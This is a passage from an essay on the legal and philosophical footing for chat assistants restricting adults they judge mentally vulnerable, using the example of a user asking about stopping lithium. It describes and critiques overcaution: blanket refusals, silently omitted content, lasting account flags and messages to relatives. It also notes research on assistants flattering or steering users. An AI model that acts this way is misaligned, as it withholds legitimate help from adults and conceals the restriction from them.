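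Nearly a dozen states have laws of this kind, according to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Attorneys general usually enforce them, but individuals can also sue in California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington. None of the laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation.

Several of them require "evidence-based methods" of detection. Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated way to predict suicide outside strict clinical settings. In one test, a chatbot treated a remark about wondering "lately" about death as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. Hanson also worries that automated systems will flag harmless frustration and intrude on people's privacy. A company that can't tell what a regulator will accept as evidence-based can easily protect itself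 by referring more people.

In principle, the same requirement could help someone the detector wrongly flagged, because using a worthless method breaks the law whether it misses people or wrongly flags them. But that person would have to show that receiving an unnecessary helpline number had injured them.

Other laws also encourage refusals. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* lists California, Illinois, Nevada and Utah among the states that restrict or prohibit unlicensed mental health services. In January 2026 Kentucky brought the first state enforcement action against a major companion chatbot provider, partly over mental health advice to minors.

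### A cheap mistake and an expensive one

None of these lawsuits, enforcement actions or statutes penalises a provider for wrongly restricting an adult it thought vulnerable. Perhaps the nearest precedent is the Dutch ruling for Uber drivers who had lost their accounts, but they had lost their work, and nobody had judged them mentally unwell.

A short calculation shows how this could affect a provider's choices. Let q be the chance that a user is at risk. A wrong restriction costs the decision-maker A, and a missed risk costs B. On average, restricting the user costs (1 − q) × A and leaving her alone costs q × B. Restricting is therefore cheaper when:

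q > A ÷ (A + B)

If the two mistakes cause equal losses, the threshold is 50%, much like the court's balance of probabilities. In the invented figures used earlier, a mistaken message to a relative causes the user a loss of 500 units and a missed risk causes a loss of 1,000. Someone who counted both losses in full would send the message only if the chance of risk were above 33%. A provider that bore the whole loss from a missed risk, but only a hundredth of the loss from a mistaken message, would do best to send it whenever the chance was above 0.5%.

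The imbalance matters less when the restriction is mild. If a user loses 2 units from a cautious answer, even someone who counted that loss in full would give the answer once the risk reached 0.2%. The calculation also assumes that a restriction prevents the harm. If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, those referrals did not prevent his death.

Providers have a commercial reason not to restrict too much, because annoyed customers leave. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's caution about mental health had made ChatGPT less useful to many people without such problems, and promised to relax it. Several of the lawsuits blame this commercial pressure for the deaths. The pressure mostly helps the majority, though, because a provider can please nearly all its customers while still giving worse answers to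 the few who mention bipolar disorder.

Privacy law also offers a little protection. Hanson explains that Washington and Connecticut heavily restrict what companies may do with health information they have inferred about someone, which includes a flag for suicidal thinking. Such laws might discourage a company from storing a flag, but they don't compensate a user for being wrongly flagged.

### Disability discrimination law

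Disability discrimination law is the best candidate for a counterweight to overprotection, because many of the illnesses that get people flagged are also disabilities. It worked in 2006, when a student sued Hunter College in New York for locking her out of her dormitory room after she went to hospital following a suicide attempt. The college settled for $65,000 and said it would drop the policy.

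In England, Wales and Scotland, the Equality Act 2010 applies to anyone who provides a service to the public, whether or not they charge for it. They may not refuse a disabled person the service, or give her a worse one, because of her disability. A mental illness counts if it substantially affects everyday life and has lasted, or is likely to last, at least a year. Bipolar disorder will usually qualify, but a week of despair after a break-up won't.

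A provider can't justify treating a user worse because of the disability itself. An assistant that gave less detail about sleeping pills to everyone who mentioned bipolar disorder would come close to breaking this rule. A user without an illness could also claim if the provider treated her worse because it believed she had one. In 2019 the Court of Appeal upheld a similar claim by a police officer after a force rejected her because of a mistaken belief about her hearing.

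The provider is in a stronger legal position if it reacts to something the disability causes, such as frantic messages at four in the morning, because it can then defend itself by showing that the restriction was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing suicide is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be about whether a milder measure would have worked. The Equality Act doesn't expressly require an individual assessment, but a provider that applied a blanket rule without considering the user would struggle to prove proportionality.

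Evidence would be easier to get than in most discrimination cases. A user could ask an assistant the same question from two fresh accounts, mention her diagnosis in only one, and repeat the test until chance was an unlikely explanation. If the answers differed enough to suggest discrimination, the provider would have to prove another reason for the difference.

But she normally has only six months to bring a claim, and she may not notice that an answer is less detailed. Any award for one reply would be small. A provider in California could also argue that the Act doesn't apply to it, since Parliament largely left the courts to decide where the Act applies.

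In the United States, Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act covers private businesses open to the public. They may impose safety requirements only on the basis of actual risks, not speculation, stereotypes or generalisations about disabled people. A business may also exclude someone who poses a "direct threat" to others, but only after an individual assessment. It must rely on current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence, and consider:

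- what the risk is, how severe it is and how long it will last
- how likely the harm is
- whether a reasonable change to the business's practices would reduce the risk.

A few messages and a classifier's score would provide little evidence for such an assessment. The direct-threat rule in Title III covers danger to other people, not to the disabled person herself. A provider that restricted a user for her own good would have to defend its rule as a necessary safety requirement.

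Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act may not apply to chat assistants. It covers "places of public accommodation", such as shops and doctors' offices, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether that includes businesses that exist only online. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, requires a connection to a physical place, and it rejected a claim against Netflix on that ground in 2015. The First Circuit, which covers much of New England, reads the law more broadly. Even where Title III applies, a user who sues can get a court order to stop the discrimination but no damages.

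### Suing the company instead of the model

A provider might reply that nobody expects to hold an infusion pump responsible for a mistake. The manufacturer is responsible for the design, and a lawsuit that changes the design protects every later patient. Similarly, OpenAI can be liable even though ChatGPT can't. In Mrs Esegbona's case, King's College Hospital paid her estate, not the hospital's discharge coordinator.

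This reply has some merit. A company that corrects a model's rule about bipolar disorder corrects it for every user, whereas striking off one doctor does nothing about the next one. Lawsuits can also bring out internal documents and test results that no individual user could obtain.

However, someone needs a reason to sue. A bereaved family has suffered an enormous loss, and lawyers will take its case. Millions of people who each received a slightly worse answer have little reason to sue, and many companies' terms prevent customers from suing as a group.

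British users may struggle with either kind of complaint. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes how the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, and the law firm AWO tested four scenarios, including a wellbeing assistant that misses a user's worsening mental health, and had difficulty finding any effective route to redress. Users can rarely get evidence of how an assistant operated in their case, and the standard of care its developer must meet is unclear. None of the four scenarios involved an adult whom an assistant had wrongly restricted.

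Holding a provider accountable for its model's design also leaves the individual judgment unexplained. Judge Coe held it against King's College Hospital that it called no witness who had looked after Mrs Esegbona. A provider could call an engineer to describe how the model was trained and how often it makes mistakes, but the engineer couldn't explain why the model had judged a particular user to be manic.

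That matters less for finding out whether a rule treats a group unfairly. A regulator could run the two-account test with thousands of paired questions and publish each provider's results, without waiting for a user to notice and sue.

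## Whether an assistant's restricting judgment can claim authority

Even if users could hold a provider to account for every wrong restriction, the provider might still have no right to restrict them. A well-insured hospital, for example, still needs a reason why its judgment of a patient's capacity should decide what happens to her. People call such a reason "authority", but the word has several meanings, and a chat assistant could have authority in one sense and lack it in the others.

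### Three kinds of authority

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical from practical authority. A theoretical authority is an expert whose judgment gives people a reason to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis does. A practical authority can change what people may or must do. When a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers acquire a duty to obey it, whatever they think of the limit.

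In capacity law, practical authority is a right to override someone's choice. A finding of incapacity changes what other people may do to the patient, but it doesn't oblige her to obey them. For example, a nurse may give her an injection that would otherwise be a battery.

A liberty to decline a request is much weaker than authority. A stranger asked for directions may refuse even if they don't know the town and have no power over the person asking.

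A finding of incapacity usually draws on expertise, but experts can't override a person's decision on their expertise alone. Two psychiatrists thought that C lacked capacity to refuse dialysis, but the hospital couldn't force it on her because the judge disagreed. A doctor's liberty to decline a request doesn't depend on the patient's capacity, so a doctor can refuse to prescribe antibiotics for a cold without assessing it first.

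Most refusals by a chat assistant resemble the refusal of antibiotics and seem to require only the liberty to decline. However, an assistant that tells a user she is probably manic also claims expertise, and one that messages her sister overrides her choice about who knows she is ill. It is less clear what an assistant needs when it refuses because it thinks she can't decide for herself.

### A question about lithium

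Suppose an adult tells an assistant that she has bipolar disorder, has thought through stopping lithium, and wants to know what to expect if she does. Lithium makes episodes of mania and depression less likely. It can also cause tremor, thirst and weight gain, and over the years it can damage the kidneys and thyroid, so people have ordinary reasons to want to stop.

The main danger of stopping is a relapse, often into mania, and the risk is greater if she stops suddenly. The risk of suicide may rise too. Doctors usually advise reducing the dose over at least four weeks, and preferably up to three months, while someone watches for early signs of illness.

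The assistant could respond in at least five ways:

- answer the question, with warnings about these risks
- ask about her situation, such as how she has been sleeping and whether her doctor knows
- refuse, and tell her to speak to her doctor
- restrict her account, so that later questions about medicines also get limited answers
- message a relative.

She controls her own tablets, so a refusal doesn't keep her on lithium. She may stop anyway, without learning that stopping suddenly is more dangerous than tapering off. But wanting to come off medication can be an early sign of mania, because people in that state often feel too well to need it. Someone becoming manic might also write that she had thought it over.

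### Authority from fair procedure

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Lazar wants the powerful to explain decisions such as which prompts ChatGPT will refuse.

Lazar argues that people who hold such power must have a right to it and use it properly, and that good intentions aren't enough to justify it. Proper use means keeping within set limits, applying public rules consistently, letting people see and answer the evidence against them, and facing correction or removal for breaking the rules. A restricting judgment made without any of this lacks authority even when it is correct. English law is sometimes similar. King's College Hospital had to pay damages for detaining Mrs Esegbona, even though a later assessment found that she lacked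 capacity to decide where to live.

An assistant that refuses to answer the lithium question has read only one message and hasn't told the user what it inferred. She therefore has very little reason to treat the refusal as a finding about her mental capacity.

Unfair procedure also weakens compliance. According to *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), people follow decisions partly because they believe them to be right or proper, and without that belief compliance becomes fragile and depends on surveillance and force. A chat user can easily evade a refusal by leaving out her diagnosis next time, but the assistant then answers in general terms, without the warnings that mattered most for her.

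A user's acceptance of a refusal doesn't show that the provider had a right to make it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) distinguishes power that people believe is legitimate from power that is. People grow reluctant to question an institution that is part of their daily lives, and automated decisions can seem more objective than they are.

Critics of the procedural view can point out that a man might decline to discuss lithium with a friend one evening because she was talking unusually fast, and nobody would demand a hearing. Lazar would allow this, because the standards relax when little is at stake or when a decision falls within someone's own sphere of freedom. They tighten when someone governs, that is, sets and enforces the rules by which an institution works. A provider with hundreds of millions of users isn't much like a friend making that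 choice, because many small effects can add up to great power when one company decides for everyone.

Lazar thinks explaining the whole system is more urgent than explaining each decision when the decisions are minor individually but important in total. The provider could publish its rule on questions about stopping psychiatric medicines, and how often the rule gives the wrong result, without holding a hearing for every woman who asks. It could show the most sensitive details only to a regulator or a parliamentary committee, which partly answers the worry that people planning suicide would learn which remarks to leave out.

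Stone and Mittelstadt raise a more difficult objection, that fair procedure governs how someone uses power but doesn't settle who is entitled to it. A provider could give reasons, hire independent reviewers and publish its error rates, and the user could still ask who had made it the judge of her state of mind. A hospital can answer that Parliament passed the Mental Capacity Act and that voters can replace Parliament. OpenAI can't give that answer, because it wrote its own rule about the flight to Iceland.

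*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes a 2024 White House memorandum that told federal agencies to provide notice, human consideration and remedies when their AI systems affected people's rights. Congress had already given these agencies their powers, and better procedure could make their use of those powers legitimate. But a private provider has been given no such power over its users' medical choices.

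A defender of fair procedure can accept all this and say that procedure is necessary for authority but not sufficient. On that view, the refusal to answer the lithium question would still lack authority, since the provider had neither a fair procedure nor a mandate.

### Authority from accuracy

Suppose trials showed that an assistant recognised early mania more reliably than most psychiatrists. Second opinions and hearings are valuable in large part because they catch mistakes, and this assistant would make few. Requiring the full procedure might then delay good advice to people who need it that night.

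The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the "service conception", is that authority has to serve the people under it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

- By following the authority, the person acts on the reasons she already has better than she would by using her own judgment.
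- In this matter, getting the decision right is more important than making it herself.
- The authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh her reasons.

If all three hold, the directive replaces her own weighing of those reasons. A patient who accepts her psychiatrist's authority on dosage takes the prescribed dose and doesn't average it with her own guess.

The woman asking about lithium may want above all to keep her job and stay out of hospital. An assistant's advice meets the first condition if it would serve those aims better than her own judgment. It is more doubtful that the advice meets the second, because she is deciding whether fewer episodes are worth a tremor and perhaps feeling flatter than she used to. The answer partly depends on what kind of life she wants, and Raz accepts that deciding such things for oneself can matter more than choosing best.

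The third condition depends on why the provider refuses. If the provider tells its assistant to refuse for fear of a lawsuit, the refusal is based on the provider's reasons, even if the assistant is right that the user is becoming ill.

An assistant that is better on average may not be better for a particular user. Suppose 100 people ask about stopping lithium. On their own, 60 would decide well by their own standards and 40 badly, and the assistant's advice is right for 85% of each group. If everyone followed it, 85 people would decide well instead of 60. It would help 34 of the 40, but nine of the 60 would do worse than if they had trusted themselves. A user who doesn't know which group she is in has good reason to listen to the assistant, but a woman who has lived with bipolar disorder for twenty years may have a fair idea which group she belongs to.

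The trials would also be hard to run. MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision-making capacity*, point out that clinicians have no gold standard for capacity, so nobody can firmly establish that a given assessment is valid. A detector trained on clinicians' findings would learn their mistakes too. Lazar argues that we can tolerate a medical treatment we don't understand because trials have tested it and because, in a good health system, we trust our doctors and share their interests. Automated judgments about people often lack all of this. For example, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts another arrest, nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

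Accuracy may be easier to study in chat than in bail decisions. A provider could give volunteers different kinds of answers about stopping medication and ask them months later how they were doing. The study would show which policy does more good, but not whether a particular woman could decide for herself.

Stone and Mittelstadt object that being good at a decision doesn't entitle anyone to make it. They imagine a brilliant investor whose friend spends on impulse. The investor would manage the friend's money better, but has no right to take it over. Raz's second condition deals with some cases like this, since people often have good reason to run their own lives. But it allows the takeover wherever the friend's independence matters less than the money. Lazar thinks people would have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that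 Raz's test also fails to identify when a democratic government is legitimate.

Raz himself added a requirement that makes some procedure necessary again. He wrote that "to exist authorities must be knowable", because people can't reliably follow an authority they can't identify. Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work imply the opposite. If the requirement holds, private test results wouldn't be enough, and users would need published evidence that the assistant was good at this particular task.

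This is awkward in mental health, because someone in a manic episode may not recognise good advice from anyone. While she is well, she could agree, for example, that if she ever asks about stopping lithium after several sleepless nights, the assistant should urge her to wait and to ring a nurse she has named. An accurate assistant acting on that agreement would have a much better claim to practical authority than one that had only scored well on tests.

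Without such an agreement, accuracy gives an assistant theoretical authority. If a well-tested assistant told her that what she described often comes before a manic episode, she would have a strong reason to believe it. But the assistant can give her that warning and still explain how people come off lithium.

### The right to decline

A provider could object that its assistant hasn't overridden anyone. It has left one question unanswered, and the woman can still read the leaflet in the box, ring a pharmacist or ask another company's assistant. A bookshop doesn't need authority over its customers to leave a book off its shelves. Stone and Mittelstadt themselves assume that companies need no new justification for powers the law has already given them, such as hiring staff, and choosing what a product does seems to be another such power.

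Private businesses also sometimes judge people's mental state. English law makes it an offence for bar staff to knowingly serve alcohol to someone who is drunk. A bartender decides on the spot, without a second opinion, and most people think this is sensible.

These are good arguments, and they cover many refusals. How far they extend depends partly on whether the customer can go elsewhere. Stone and Mittelstadt explain that consent to someone's power must be informed and voluntary, and it isn't voluntary without reasonable alternatives. They think consent can justify automated decisions when little is at stake, but not when people can't reasonably do without the service. Poorer and more isolated people have fewer alternatives. A woman whose next psychiatric appointment is four months away, and who would be embarrassed to ask at the village pharmacy, depends more on the assistant than someone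 with a private doctor does.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about the state. John Locke thought people could tacitly consent to a government by living under it. David Hume, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, compared this to claiming that a man carried aboard a ship against his will consents to the captain's command by not jumping into the sea. A chat user can close the app, so she is much freer than Hume's passenger. But changing companies may not help her much if a few companies supply nearly all the assistants and their models make similar mistakes.

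Scale matters too, as it does for the procedural view, and so does the provider's reason for refusing. Lazar describes how governments left online platforms to enforce copyright and set penalties for those that did too little. The platforms then removed more than the law required, because that was cheap and protected them from penalties. Similarly, a provider that restricts users to satisfy a state law on suicide detection is partly enforcing public policy, so its refusal is less like a shopkeeper's private choice.

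The shop comparison also works better for some grounds of refusal than others. An assistant that won't discuss stopping lithium with anyone has a gap in its service, but one that explains it to medical students and worried relatives and not to a woman with bipolar disorder has made a judgment about her. Discrimination law may forbid that, even if businesses are generally free to turn customers away.

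The bartender also singles people out, as a provider might reply, but the bartender can see the customer and the judgment lasts for one evening. Another drink would also make the customer drunker, whereas facts about reducing lithium slowly could make the woman safer.

The right to decline covers only open refusals. A shop may refuse to sell someone cough syrup, but it may not water the syrup down and sell it under the same label. An assistant that silently leaves out half the answer is doing something closer to selling the watered-down syrup, because the user thinks she has what she asked for. The right also doesn't cover sending a message to a relative, since that isn't a way of declining.

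### Care without a finding

People often respond to signs of trouble without deciding whether the person has capacity. A pharmacist who hears that a customer plans to stop lithium will probably ask whether her psychiatrist knows, explain the danger of stopping suddenly and tell her what to look out for. An assistant could do much the same.

In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) develop this into a framework. They object to blanket refusals because these take useful help away from everyone and push people towards less regulated systems. They also object to putting users in vulnerable groups, because vulnerability changes and a label can become an excuse to ignore what the person says about herself. They propose instead that an assistant respond to the situation in the conversation. It can recognise, without diagnosing psychosis, that agreeing with a user's fears of persecution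 would be unsafe.

They set four limits on such judgments:

- The assistant infers only what it needs for the response.
- Its assessment expires with the situation and doesn't become a lasting label.
- The user can disagree, and her disagreement affects what happens next.
- The response is proportionate and, where possible, reversible.

A woman managing bipolar disorder who shows no sign of crisis fits what Xu and colleagues call a "sustained burden". They say such users need practical, non-judgmental help and shouldn't automatically get a crisis response. The assistant should treat her account of herself as evidence, not as a symptom. It would tell her what people experience when they stop lithium, why doctors reduce the dose slowly and which early signs matter, and would suggest planning the reduction with her prescriber.

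London and Heidari (2023) support this in *Beneficent Intelligence*, where they argue that an AI system assists a person if it helps her advance the plans that matter to her. Help that isn't tied to her plans can be well meant and still be unjustified paternalism.

A sceptic will suspect that the assistant is still making a finding about the user. If it gives one user a worse answer than another because her messages suggest mania, it has judged her, whatever the provider calls it. Calling the judgment care might make things worse, because she can't contest a finding that nobody admits making. OpenAI's approved reply to the sleepless traveller has this problem.

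Defenders of this approach can answer the objection by limiting what an assistant may do out of care. An assistant that adds a warning, a question or a phone number still gives the user everything she would otherwise have had, so it needs no finding about her ability to decide. If it withholds facts because it concludes that she can't handle them, it has made the kind of judgment for which capacity law requires safeguards.

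Information that is dangerous in itself, such as how many tablets would kill someone, is a partial exception. Because of the danger, an assistant can withhold it from anyone who may be suicidal, without judging their capacity.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that current systems can't reliably do what their framework prescribes. An assistant with poor judgment might ask about sleep so often that the user gives up. But that would harm her less than a refusal based on equally poor judgment.

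### Firm answers and satisfied users

The same framework contains a serious objection to simply answering. Xu and colleagues argue that surface agreement is not evidence of autonomy. They warn that a user can state a decision firmly because someone is pressuring her, or be perfectly satisfied because she has gradually handed her judgment over to the system.

Suppose the woman's partner keeps telling her that lithium has made her dull and that he'll leave unless she stops taking it. She might write the same confident message. She might also write it after months of discussing her treatment with the assistant, which agreed each time that she seemed much better, until stopping felt like her own idea.

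Some evidence suggests that user satisfaction is a poor guide. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual in Claude conversations that carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions.

However, this evidence doesn't favour refusal. Satisfied users may have been led astray by an assistant that steers them, just as they may have been by one that agrees with them. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI risks disempowering a user when it substitutes its own values for hers, however well intentioned it is. They also warn against treating all deference as harmful, since people can sensibly choose to rely on someone else.

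Doubts about firm answers can also become impossible to rebut. If an assistant treats hesitation as a sign that a user can't decide and confidence as a sign that somebody has pressured her, nothing she writes could show that the decision is hers. The first judge's reasoning in CT's case was circular in much the same way.

The assistant would do better to ask how she reached the decision. It could ask what she dislikes about lithium, whether anyone is pushing her to stop, and whether she'd stay on it if a lower dose cured the tremor. If she says her partner has threatened to leave, the assistant can point out that this is pressure and mention other sources of support. In England, the High Court can sometimes protect adults from coercion even if they have capacity, but someone has to bring it evidence. Withholding the facts about lithium would make her more dependent on her partner's account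 of them.

### When a clinician adopts the output

Hospitals may use similar software to help assess capacity, and its output can gain an authority there that it lacks in a chat. MacIntyre and colleagues suggest that AI could screen patients, identify those who have been poorly informed or face a language barrier, and propose questions for the clinician to ask. It might also prevent some unnecessary assessments, which they see as a benefit because assessments carry risks and doctors disproportionately request them for patients from minority groups.

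Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, propose a more detailed arrangement for consent to treatment:

1. A doctor discusses the patient's goals and values with her.
2. She talks to a clinically tested language model, at home and for as long as she likes.
3. The model produces a report of her questions and of any gaps in her understanding, including signs that she may lack capacity or that someone is pressuring her.
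4. The doctor reads the report, talks to her about the gaps and confirms whether she consents.

Suppose a patient's hospital report includes a note that she may not understand the risk of relapse. A chat assistant's classifier could produce much the same note, which may lead straight to a refusal. In the hospital, a doctor explains the risk again and checks whether she can use the explanation. If the doctor then finds that she lacks capacity, the doctor records the reasons, and she can challenge them.

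The output is no more accurate in the hospital, but it gains standing there because a responsible doctor has tested it, adopted it and agreed to answer for it. This favours the procedural view. The added standing depends on the doctor really testing the output, since a doctor who signs every report unread adds almost nothing.

An AI's accuracy could be a fair reason to defer to its judgment. MacIntyre and colleagues ask what should happen if an AI consistently outperforms doctors at assessing capacity, since a doctor who overruled it might harm patients, much like one who ignored a radiologist's reading of a scan. They want guidelines on when a doctor may overrule the system. They also warn that clinicians can't see how such a model reached its conclusion, and that it may have absorbed bias from its training data. They wrote in 2023, and models have improved a lot since, but a hospital would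 still need to decide who should answer for a mistake.

The proposal from Allen and colleagues also shows how much an assistant's refusal to answer differs from what capacity law requires. They want language models to help patients understand their options and weigh them against their own values. The Mental Capacity Act requires practicable steps to help the person decide before a finding of incapacity, and a clear explanation of what happens when people stop lithium is one of those steps.

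### Five responses to the same question

The table applies the four views to the woman's original message, before she has said anything to suggest an emergency.

| Response | Fair procedure | Accuracy | Right to decline | Care without a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with warnings | Acceptable, since it overrides nothing | Good, if it helps her act on her own reasons | The provider's choice | Preferred |
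| Questions about her situation | Acceptable, if she knows why it asks | Useful, because her answers improve the advice | The provider's choice | Good alongside an answer, but not as a test she must pass |
| Refusal | Carries no weight as a judgment of her mind | Justified only if it demonstrably serves her reasons | Acceptable if open and not based on her diagnosis | Wrong |
| Restricted account | Needs notice, reasons and an appeal | Needs proof that the judgment stays accurate over time | Doubtful, because it stores a judgment about her | Wrong, because it outlasts the situation |
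| Message to a relative | Needs an independent check and a legal basis or her consent | Needs near certainty, and preferably her earlier agreement | Not covered | Wrong |

All four views allow the assistant to answer with warnings, which doesn't require a right to override her. If it explains the risks well, she has reason to believe it. None of the views would support messaging a relative based on this question alone.

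They also agree, perhaps less obviously, that an assistant shouldn't leave material out of an answer without telling the user. If she doesn't know about the restriction, she can't challenge it, check whether it serves her reasons, correct the assumption behind it or know to take her question elsewhere.

They disagree mainly about open refusals. Only someone who relies on the right to decline can easily defend one. Even then, the provider would do better to refuse everyone who asks the question than to refuse only people with bipolar disorder.

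Now suppose she adds that she stopped the tablets five days ago, hasn't slept for three nights and has never felt better. She may well be becoming manic, and she may or may not be able to decide about her treatment. The assistant doesn't have to know whether she can, because either way it should tell her plainly that stopping suddenly can set off an episode and that going without sleep and feeling this good look like early signs of one. It should also urge her to call her mental health team or an urgent helpline that day, and it can offer to help her work out what to say.
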